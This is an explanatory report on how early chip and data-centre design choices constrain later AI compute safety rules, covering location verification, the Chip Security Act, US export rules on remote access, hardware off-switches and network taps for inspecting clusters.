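# How early hardware and data-centre design choices can foreclose later safety requirements for AI compute

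## What is decided early, how long it lasts, and what lock-in means

AI data centres house the computers that train and run artificial-intelligence models. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, most of it on data centres, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), expects that sum to rise by another 75% in 2026. Safety requirements are rules on how operators secure, monitor, verify or shut down AI compute. Most of the requirements that might apply to these data centres do not exist yet. A government could later require that chips report their location, that operators log what their machines are training, that a site withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service, or that someone be able to shut the whole site down.

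Work on such rules has started, but slowly. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards institute NIST, lays the groundwork for security guidelines on the computing equipment. It leaves the building, its power and its cooling to a separate project.

When a rule takes effect late, there is already an installed base, which is all the equipment of a given kind in use on that date. Legacy stock is the part of the installed base that predates the rule and does not meet it. Owners can retrofit legacy stock (change it after it has entered service), run it until it wears out, or ask for an exemption. Their choice depends a good deal on what they and their suppliers settled years before at the design freeze, the date after which nobody can change a chip or building design without starting part of it again.

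### The layers, from the outside in

According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, costs $32 billion including the computers, draws about as much power as Seattle, and takes around two years to build. Access to electricity determines where such a campus is built. Distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than a cable takes to carry it.

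The wait for a grid connection is often the longest in the project. The IEA reports that waits can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Latitude Media's *Global grid congestion puts 20% of data center projects at risk* (2025) reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia and about ten in the Netherlands. If the grid has to grow, a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to a 2025 IEA report. Some developers build their own gas plants instead, as at Abilene, though a new turbine can take around five years to arrive.

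The buildings inside the fence are plain shells with floors designed for heavy loads. A single loaded rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to the agency's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so designers specify reinforced slabs. Transformers lower the grid voltage, heavy conductors carry the current to the computer halls, and batteries and diesel generators supply power during interruptions. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and transfers it to a water loop, and chillers or cooling towers outside remove it.

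The racks are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. A hall's designers therefore commit to floors, pipes and conductors before they know what equipment the hall will have to support.

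The central components are accelerators, which are chips built for AI training and inference, each packaged with its own fast memory. A very fast scale-up network links the chips within a rack, and a slower scale-out network links the racks to each other.

The last layer is firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware. Much of it sits outside the accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson describe a small management processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators monitor the machine, cut its power and update its firmware, all independently of the operating system. A monitoring or shutdown rule could plausibly use that processor. An intruder could also use it, and the draft lists several known weaknesses.

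### How long each layer takes and lasts

Estimates of building time differ, partly because the projects differ. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for a data centre and one to three years for one that draws a gigawatt or more. It also notes that xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days and that Meta's Hyperion will need four to five years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI follows by satellite. *Integrated Design Principles*, from the engineering society ASHRAE, gives 24 to 36 months for conventional construction and 16 to 20 months with factory-made modules. The racks and networks go in near the end. When Epoch AI dates a site from satellite images, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation.

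Petrie and Aarne (2025, *Part II*) study hardware that would let AI developers prove what their chips are doing. They guess that a change would take one to four years to reach all leading accelerator designs. Older chips remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale, a range they take from Epoch's data. Together, these figures give 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on a feature until chips without it have dropped out of frontier development, or longer if the growth of the chip stock slows.

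Most published lead times are measured from an order or from ground-breaking, so the second column below approximates the time since design freeze and is probably a little short. The service lives marked "assumed" are rules of thumb, useful for little more than ranking the layers.

| Layer | From design freeze to service | Service life | Can the owner change it in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and grid connection | Up to 5–10 years for a connection in many places (IEA); 4–8 years for a new line (IEA) | 30 years or more (assumed) | Location no; a larger connection means another wait |
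| Building | 1–3 years (Epoch AI); just over 1 to 3.6 years (GlobeSt); 16–36 months (ASHRAE) | 25 years or more (assumed) | Fittings yes; floors, ceiling heights and layout only with major works |
| Power distribution | 2–3 years for transformers (IEA) | 15–30 years (assumed) | Yes, in sections, with downtime |
| Cooling | With the building | 15–25 years (assumed) | Sometimes, with downtime |
| Racks | About 5 months from finished roof to operation (Epoch AI) | One or two chip generations (assumed) | Owners usually swap the whole rack |
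| Networks | As for racks | As for racks (assumed) | Scale-out yes; scale-up mostly comes with the rack |
| Accelerators | 1–4 years for a design change; about 6 months from order to delivery (Petrie and Aarne; Epoch AI) | 2.7–3.9 years in frontier use, longer in other work (Petrie and Aarne) | Circuits no; attached parts sometimes |
| Firmware | Weeks to months (assumed) | Until the next update | Yes, with the manufacturer's signature |

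The outer layers are slow to build and slow to replace. Accelerator designs also take years to change, but the chips themselves are replaced quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A rule on chips therefore affects about two thirds of the investment, but only for a few years, while a rule on walls, pipes or substations affects a smaller share, spent on assets that owners expect to use for decades.

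### Lock-in and foreclosure

Lock-in means that past investment has made switching to another design more expensive than choosing that design at the start would have been. Nearly everything in a data centre meets that definition, but it often matters little because owners can still comply with a later requirement by paying somewhat more. Foreclosure is more worrying. It occurs when lock-in is strong enough that lawmakers drop, weaken or postpone a later requirement, or that owners cannot meet it. This can happen because the change is physically impossible, because it is too expensive or requires too much downtime, or because the owners of existing equipment win an exemption.

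Physical impossibility is clearest in chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a requirement depends on a circuit inside the accelerator, nobody can add that circuit to an existing chip. A site's construction history can't be changed either. Thousands of workers from many firms build a gigawatt site, and Epoch AI notes that vetting them all is hard. If a later rule required that only vetted people had ever worked on the building, the owner of a finished site could search it for planted devices but could not go back and vet the builders. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

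However, some requirements are impossible to meet whatever was decided early. Gigawatt sites need so much outdoor cooling equipment that satellites can spot them, so a rule that they stay hidden would fail at new sites as well as old ones. A requirement is also usually impossible only for individual units, not for the whole fleet, since the owner of a chip that lacks a required circuit can still buy a different chip.

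Added cost makes a later safety requirement less feasible by degrees, and nobody knows how much would rule one out for AI compute. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might accept their proposal if it raised costs by 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% if it had high-level support. Those figures are for equipment that has the feature from the start. A retrofit adds downtime, which can easily cost more than the parts. If computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch estimates, and loses its value evenly over four years, each month that a one-gigawatt site stands idle wastes about $625 million of hardware value, before counting lost revenue. A cheap change that closes the whole site for a few months may therefore be unaffordable, even for an operator that could afford a more expensive change made rack by rack.

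An exemption can foreclose a requirement that engineers could meet without much trouble. Lawmakers often apply a rule only to new equipment and exempt what already exists, a practice known as grandfathering. Existing owners know that a rule would affect them and what compliance would cost, and they can reasonably argue that it would be unfair because they invested under the old rules. AI data centres also have political support. The IEA counts at least 37 US states that had tax incentives for data centres by late 2025, and says national policymakers increasingly see the sites as essential infrastructure. I would not rely too heavily on this support, because the same report also finds that local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in a single quarter of 2025. Those were planned projects, though, and stopping one is different from ordering changes to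 a data centre that is already running.

High retrofit costs also strengthen the case for an exemption. A feature that makes later compliance cheap weakens that case, so it may be more useful politically than its engineering value suggests.

### When it pays to prepare

A readiness provision is a cheap feature or reserved space, included at the start, that makes a later requirement cheaper to meet. Examples include empty cable ducts and spare floor area near the computer halls. Some provisions exist by accident. The server trays in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have eight slots for storage drives, which operators may not all fill, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a monitoring device could plug into a free one. Operators already pay for spare capacity when they expect to need it, and often request a larger grid connection than their first servers require.

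At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the computer scientist Adam Wierman argued for making every element of a data centre more flexible because AI's growth is so uncertain. Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago added that solutions have to be cost-effective or few operators will adopt them. Both were talking about energy, but the same trade-off between flexibility and cost applies to safety requirements, and simple arithmetic shows when flexibility is worth its cost.

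Let c be the cost of the provision at construction and p the chance that the requirement comes while the asset is in service. Let R be the cost of the retrofit without preparation and r its cost with preparation. Preparing saves R − r if the requirement comes and nothing if it does not, so the provision pays if

p(R − r) > c, or equivalently p > c/(R − r).

Suppose, for illustration, that the provision costs $100 million, the unprepared retrofit $1.5 billion and the prepared one $0.5 billion. The saving is $1 billion, so the provision pays if p exceeds 10%. For a one-gigawatt site at Epoch's typical cost, $100 million is about 0.2% of the investment. The idle hardware described above would waste $1 billion in about seven weeks.

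If no retrofit is possible, R becomes the cost of replacing or closing the asset. If R is $14 billion, Epoch's figure for everything in a gigawatt site except the computing hardware, and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold drops to about 0.7%. Even a remote chance of the requirement then justifies the provision, as long as the owner believes the government would enforce it.

Discounting pushes the other way. The owner pays c now and saves R − r only when the requirement arrives, and money in the future is worth less than money today. With a yearly discount rate d and a requirement that arrives after t years, the condition becomes

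p(R − r)/(1 + d)^t > c.

At a discount rate of 8% a year, the 10% threshold rises to about 15% if the requirement is five years off and about 22% if it is ten years off. For a government that discounts at 3%, the ten-year threshold is only about 13%. An empty duct can therefore be a good investment for the public but not for a company, even when the government and the company agree on how likely the requirement is.

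A short service life weakens the case further, because the requirement is less likely to be introduced in that time. Suppose the chance is 3% each year. Over a building's 25-year life, the total chance is 53%, but over a chip's four-year life it is only 11.5%. Suppose also that the rule gives owners two years to comply. Owners whose chips are already in their third year when the rule is introduced can wait, because the chips will retire before the deadline. Only a rule introduced in the first two years forces a retrofit, and the chance of that is about 6%, below the threshold in the example. For the building, the chance falls only from 53% to 50%. In general, R should stand for the cheapest way to comply without preparation, which for accelerators will often be to retire the old ones and buy compliant replacements. This assumes that compliant replacements are on sale, which depends on chip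 designers having started work years earlier.

Waiting costs the owner little, but the owner's calculation leaves out the risk that unprotected hardware poses to the public in the meantime. An owner who expects to be exempt has even less reason to prepare, because p is strictly the chance that the requirement comes and also applies to equipment already in service. An owner who thinks that half of such rules will spare existing sites needs a 20% chance of a rule, instead of 10%, before preparing makes sense. Owners who reason this way skip the cheap provision, and the expensive retrofit they later face strengthens their argument for the exemption they had counted on.

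Here p must be the chance of a rule that the particular provision would help meet, because a duct laid for monitoring cables is no help if the eventual rule concerns wall thickness. That favours general provisions, such as spare space, spare power and free slots, over equipment designed around a guess at what a future law will say. Specialised equipment also ages. ASHRAE warns that a cooling unit ordered a year ahead may be out of date when it arrives.

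## Location checks on AI chips: a requirement that existing chips may be able to meet

Some readiness provisions cost regulators nothing because a manufacturer has already built them for another purpose. Location verification, a technical check on where a chip is, seems to rely on such a provision. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and officials want to know whether chips shipped to other countries, such as Malaysia, have stayed there. Nvidia did not design the accelerators now in service for this check, but many of them could probably support it with new software.

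### How the check works

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses a secret key stored in its circuits to sign the number, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody knew the number.
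4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Let T be the round-trip time, s the shortest time in which the chip could produce a signature, and v the speed of the signal. The signal has to go out and come back, so the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v(T − s)/2.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 12 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign it. That leaves at most 10 milliseconds for the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route runs by radio, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so the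 chip is not in either place.

A slow reply gives much less information about the chip's location. If the same exchange takes 30 milliseconds, the fibre limit is 2,800 km, a range that includes part of southern China, but the chip could still be in the next building, behind a congested connection. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer, so the check can confirm that a chip is where its owner claims but can hardly ever establish that it is somewhere else. Replies from several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within the distance limit for every server.

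Location checks are imprecise near borders. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds at least 100 km to the distance limit, so no realistic internet measurement could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across a narrow strait. This hardly matters for keeping chips out of a distant country, but it would be a serious problem for a rule that treated neighbouring countries differently.

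For s, a verifier can subtract only the minimum time that signing can take, so any extra time a chip spends signing counts as distance. Chip makers never had a reason to make signing fast, so some chips might need a firmware change before the measurement is useful. This is an inference, and the need for a change probably varies by chip model.

### Why the chips were ready

This scheme needs a server, a clock, some code and a secret key. The key is the difficult part because it has to be unique to the chip and very hard to extract. The manufacturer must therefore provide for it in the silicon.

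Nvidia had already provided such keys for commercial reasons. A bank that rents accelerators from a cloud company may not want that company to see its data. For customers like that, Nvidia gave the H100, announced in 2022, a mode called confidential computing. The mode includes attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and of the software it is running. A customer can use the proof to confirm that a genuine chip in a known state will handle the data. A location server needs the same proof and must also measure how long the chip takes to reply.

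Nvidia had therefore paid for the protected key before any lawmaker asked for location checks, and the remaining cost is mostly software. For a chip without such a key, replacement may be the cheapest reliable way to comply. The number of these chips still in use depends on how fast newer generations replace them.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software on these features. Nvidia planned to release it first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation, and was studying options for older chips. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software. Called Fleet Intelligence, it can track processors' locations for US government audits.

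Nvidia set this condition for its own customers, so it shows only that the company considers the tracking workable, not how well the software would resist an owner determined to defeat it. Still, eight or nine months earlier the chip industry was telling Congress that such tracking might be infeasible.

### What else can change after a chip is sold

Location checks are an easy requirement to meet because the chip has to do so little. Other requirements would need the chip to record what it is doing, or to stop working unless it has permission. Whether an existing chip can meet them depends on how fundamental the changes to the chip would have to be.

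**Software** is the shallowest level. A manufacturer can write and distribute a monitoring program in weeks without changing the chip, but the owner controls the machine and can remove the program. Software is therefore enough where the owner wants to comply, or where a missing report has consequences, such as an inspection or the loss of future deliveries.

Firmware gives the manufacturer more control, because a modern accelerator will generally run only firmware its maker has signed, so the owner cannot simply write a version that omits the new function. A manufacturer could use firmware to speed up the signing of location replies, or to make a chip slow down when it has not received a fresh permission. But the owner of a chip already in service may decline the update, and a flaw in the existing firmware may let a capable attacker bypass it. The designers largely determined how much firmware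 can safely enforce when they chose the chip's protections.

**An added device or enclosure** requires a person to visit the machine. Petrie and Aarne study a system they call Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, which has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks whether its use follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and accelerator from physical tampering. The options they examine range from firmware changes to custom hardware. The monitoring device in a free drive slot, mentioned earlier, is one of the lighter ones.

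The labour would be considerable but not prohibitive. A gigawatt of servers at 100 kilowatts a rack comes to 10,000 racks. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have 18 computing trays each, which makes 180,000 trays. If a technician needs 20 minutes to add a plug-in device to each tray, which is a guess, the job takes 60,000 hours, or 15 working weeks for a team of 100. Each tray is out of use only briefly, so the loss of computing time is tiny compared with closing the site. An enclosure would be much harder to add, because it has to fit around boards that already have cooling plates, pipes and cables attached. Nobody seems to have published a trial of either retrofit on a large cluster.

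A device outside the accelerator can observe traffic that leaves the server, or what the machine reports about itself, but it cannot directly observe what passes between the accelerator's processor and its memory. Some rules may not require that access, because inspectors could learn a good deal from the traffic between machines. Proposals to monitor whole clusters take this approach.

**New silicon** is necessary where the function has to sit in the path of the computation. Petrie and Aarne favour a flexHEG design called an "interlock", which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the accelerator's data paths so that it can check data as they enter and leave, and block an operation that breaks a rule. Designers have to lay out those connections before manufacture. Petrie and Aarne think the technology could be developed by 2027, but installing it across the fleet would take longer.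 Given the design and replacement times set out earlier, most frontier hardware might lack an interlock into the 2030s.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout each accelerator. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's licensing authority signs a permission that includes that number. The block checks the signature and lets the circuits it guards work only if the permission is valid. Because the number changes, the owner cannot reuse an old permission.

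A single off-switch would need far less design work, and firmware could imitate one. Petrie wants thousands because a well-equipped attacker might open a chip and disable one switch, but disabling thousands spread among the working circuits would take far more work. The switches use standard circuit components, so existing factories could make them, but because they are spread through the chip, they have to be part of its original layout and can't be added later.

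Within months, a government can therefore get some of the chips already in use to report their location. If it wants an off-switch that the owner cannot remove, it has to wait for new designs and then for old chips to be retired. A weaker off-switch in firmware could come sooner. Whether that would be good enough depends on whether the expected attacker is, for example, a commercial operator with a contract to protect or a state intelligence service.

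### The Chip Security Act

Congress has mostly focused on the easier requirements in this range. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version the same month. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using techniques that were already feasible. It left stronger features for a later study.

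The 180-day deadline was workable only because the chips already had attestation. No company can design, test and manufacture a new accelerator in six months. If the bill had required a new circuit, its sponsors would have had to choose between a deadline several years away and a ban on exporting nearly every AI chip then on sale.

Manufacturers opposed it anyway. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, John Neuffer, rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that hurried legislation could damage foreign trust in American chips.

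On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed. Congress had yet to vote on the final package, but it was likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century. A year earlier, however, a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House had got another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

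According to Eastland, the measure would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. "Inventory monitoring" is looser than the location verification in the 2025 version. Depending on how the department interprets the term, an exporter might satisfy the rule with good records and regular reports, without any signed replies. That would make the requirement easier for older chips to meet, but also easier for a dishonest owner to evade.

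Because the requirement covers only chips "sent abroad", it leaves out a large part of the installed base. It does not cover chips in American data centres, although the United States has more AI computing capacity than any other country. It also does not cover accelerators that Chinese companies design and make for themselves. A chip that was already in a foreign data centre when the requirement took effect seems to be exempt too until somebody moves or resells it, because the 2025 version applied before an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country.

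This is a common kind of partial regulation, which covers new shipments and mostly exempts old ones. Oddly, the exemption has little to do with engineering, since many of the exempt chips could run the same software as the covered ones. One reason for it is that export law ties duties to transactions. When a chip stays in its rack, the exporter doesn't need to apply for a licence, so the department has no licence to put conditions on.

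### Regulating use instead of the chip

In November 2026 the Commerce Department avoided part of that problem with an interim rule from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) governs what a data centre does with the chips it has, and requires no new feature on any chip.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American accelerators, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing back into China. A location check would not have flagged these chips, because they were where their owners said they were.

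Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing to certain customers. These are customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

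The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Roughly 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold, which is a small cluster by present standards. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from TechCrunch. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count together.

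Two provisions of the rule apply to chips that are already installed. Under the first, a licence becomes necessary if, after the original export, a data centre "starts providing, directly or indirectly, significant volumes of compute" to the companies concerned. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the licence, and Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if that party had no role in the original sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can therefore become subject to a new authorisation requirement. The second provision covers data centres that were already supplying such customers when the rule appeared. They have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence if they want to continue, "or face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender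 systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

| Situation of the chip | Chip Security Act | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exported after the requirement begins | Needs a tracking or monitoring mechanism | Needs a licence for the restricted use, or for the five listed countries |
| Already abroad, not moved | Apparently exempt | Covered if it supplies the restricted customers above the threshold |
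| Already abroad, then resold or moved | Covered in the 2025 version | Covered if the new use or destination is restricted |
| In a US data centre, never exported | Exempt | Apparently exempt, since the duty depends on exports and transfers abroad |

The threat of "future export restrictions" can influence only operators that want more American chips. Most do, because accelerators lose their value for frontier work within about four years. This fast replacement gives the department leverage over old equipment that a regulator of hospitals or power plants would not have. The department has less leverage over operators that can switch to Chinese accelerators or are content to run their existing chips until they fail. This is an inference from the rule's design, as the first 90-day period does not end until February 2027.

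The affected owners have a fairly good case if they argue that they invested under the old rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the same agency that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations. The agency now maintains that a 2023 restriction had covered such renting all along, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Hogan Lovells (2026) reports that under more lenient guidance only months earlier, dated 31 May 2026, data centres that had received controlled chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them "until further notice".

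WilmerHale also questions whether the agency has legal authority over remote access. The agency had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one, and a court might agree. Congress could settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, which also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese companies. Eastland reports that the act is in the same defence package.

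Even if the rule stands, it depends heavily on paperwork. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, and to treat a refusal to supply that information as a warning sign. Nothing on the chip confirms who is renting it. The department has avoided the retrofit problem by accepting weaker evidence, but a rule that needed stronger evidence would bring the problem back.

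### Do built-in controls make chips less safe?

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against mandatory controls, writing that a built-in means of disabling or controlling a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. Intruders have misused access built into telephone networks for the police, which gives the concern some weight. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, when the Chip Security Act was only a proposal.

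The argument against an off-switch is strong. Someone could keep forbidden chips running by stealing the keys used to sign permissions, or stop lawful chips, perhaps a whole country's at once, by interrupting the supply of permissions. Hospitals and banks might depend on those chips. Designers can reduce the danger by requiring several parties to sign, or by issuing permissions that last longer than an outage, though longer permissions also let a chip in the wrong hands keep working for longer.

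Reber's objection applies far less to location checks than to controls that can change a chip's work, read its data or turn it off, though opponents of the Chip Security Act have tended to treat the two as one. A chip that signs a random number gives the server none of those powers. The chip already has the attestation feature, and removing the location software would not remove it. The check does add a program on the operator's machines and a database of where valuable chips are, and both need protection.

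Another objection is that the checks are unreliable. A check in effect locates a key, so it works only if the key never leaves the chip. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, and network faults can also cause a check to fail. If a million chips report once a month and 0.1% of the checks fail by accident, officials will have to distinguish 1,000 false alarms a month from any real ones.

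How much that matters depends on what follows a failed check. If the chip shuts down automatically, 1,000 errors a month is unacceptable. If a failed check leads to a second attempt, then a phone call, and finally an inspection of the few sites whose operators cannot explain the failure, the same error rate is tolerable, and the check still helps decide where to send inspectors. The Commerce Department can change those consequences later without modifying the chips.

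## Inspecting clusters already built: network taps and limits on chip-to-chip links

Checking a chip's location does not show what it is doing. Suppose a treaty forbids training new models above a certain size, and an outside inspector has to confirm that a cluster only runs existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies), one on security features inside the chips, one on sensors such as power meters, and one on network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing along a cable. Engineers can add some taps to a running cluster. Others would need changes that only the network's manufacturer could make, so an operator's choice of network affects what an inspector can later see.

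### What a tap records

The easiest place for a tap is the edge of the data centre, where a limited number of cables carry all traffic in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for this location. It has to satisfy both the inspector, who suspects the operator of hiding work, and the operator, who worries that the inspector will steal its models.

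1. The device copies everything that enters or leaves and computes a hash of each batch. A hash is a short code that anyone holding the data can recompute, but that nobody can turn back into the data.
2. The inspector receives the hashes and notes when each one arrived. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is going out.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
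4. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check that it gives the recorded output.

The inspector can get by with a fairly small sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector tests k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 tests give a 96% chance, whether the site produced a million records or a trillion.

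Cankaya and colleagues intend the device for existing sites with 100,000 accelerators or more. A major limitation is that an operator could still train a forbidden model inside the site. The tap would only make it hard to get the model out unnoticed, and even that depends on physical checks for hidden cables and radios. An operator might also smuggle data out inside ordinary-looking answers. The device is still a design, and a software simulation of it handled only about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. But existing network equipment already does similar work at that speed.

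To learn what happens inside the site, an inspector needs taps between the servers or between the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues propose that these taps log a random sample of the traffic, including kernels, the small programs that accelerators execute. Sampling is unavoidable because a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The inspector's computers would rerun some kernels to confirm that they do what the operator claims, then compare the log with the operator's account of the work.

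An inspector could learn something about a cluster's work from the timing of its network traffic, without reading the data. In large training runs the chips exchange results in lockstep, so a healthy link alternates between running at full speed and sitting idle. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on the company's data-centre network, describes switches that already record this pattern microsecond by microsecond. Nvidia uses the records to find faulty machines, but an inspector could probably use them to recognise synchronised training. An operator could disguise the pattern by running the chips less efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes countering this by giving inspectors brief access to the code. The inspectors would record the pattern that approved work makes on that cluster, give up their access, and ask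 to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

None of this can yet prove that a cluster ran only the programs its operator declared, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They expect external devices to leave fairly wide margins of error even when the devices work well. Taps are therefore better for enforcing a rule against very large training runs than a rule against small ones.

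Encryption can also stop a tap from reading the data moving between chips. Confidential computing, the mode that made location checks possible, can encrypt that data. To make it readable, the operator would have to share the keys, if the hardware allows it, or turn the mode off during normal work. A feature that made one later requirement easier to meet could therefore make another harder, so adding security to a chip may not prepare it for every rule.

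### What moves out of sight in a rack-scale network

Baker and colleagues distinguish two levels of links. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, follow fairly open specifications, and run through separate cards, cables and switches that a technician can replace. Links between individual chips carry terabytes a second over proprietary technology such as Nvidia's NVLink, and the links between a chip and its memory sit inside the same package as the chip. Adding a tap at this second level would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

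For its GB300 NVL72 rack, Nvidia lists a scale-up network inside the rack that runs at 1.8 terabytes a second per chip, counting both directions, or 900 gigabytes a second each way. It lists the scale-out network that leaves the rack at 800 gigabits a second per chip, or 100 gigabytes a second, each way, which is a ninth of the bandwidth inside the rack.

The ratio was the same in the older H100 servers, at 450 gigabytes a second against 50. But the number of chips sharing the fast network has grown from eight in those servers to 72 in the current rack. A job that needed 72 H100s had to run on nine servers, and the traffic between the servers crossed links that an inspector could tap. Now 72 chips can work together without sending any of that traffic out of the rack.

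Rack-scale networks seem to make later inspection harder, though this is inferred from link speeds and appears to be untested. The effect depends on the size of the job. A frontier training run uses far more chips than a rack holds, so much of its traffic must still cross the scale-out network. The work an inspector could no longer see would mostly be medium-sized, such as training a smaller model or running a large one for a forbidden purpose.

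One option in Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal has the same limitation. It would replace the network interface card, which connects a server to the scale-out network, with a version that also checks the traffic passing through it and can block a forbidden operation. Petrie and Aarne think a third party might be able to build the card without the chip manufacturer. In a 72-chip rack, however, the card could check only the traffic sent over the slower scale-out network. Nvidia could perhaps add a recording function to the switches inside the rack, as it has done for its scale-out switches, but then the inspector would have to trust Nvidia.

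A one-gigawatt site with 10,000 racks would need 10,000 taps at one per rack, or 720,000 at one per chip. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer taps means accepting larger errors.

### Slowing the links instead of reading them

An inspector who cannot read the traffic may still be able to limit it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, keeping links fast within each pod but making links between pods extremely slow. This works because training and inference (running a finished model) send very different amounts of data between pods.

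A common way to train a large model is to give each pod a copy of it and a different share of the data. After every batch, the pods exchange gradients, which are the corrections that each pod has computed for the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart work through the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, each gradient takes 2 bytes, and a batch takes 6.2 seconds:

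405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 s ≈ 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

For inference, only text has to enter and leave the pod, in units called tokens. A 128-chip pod can read about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token:

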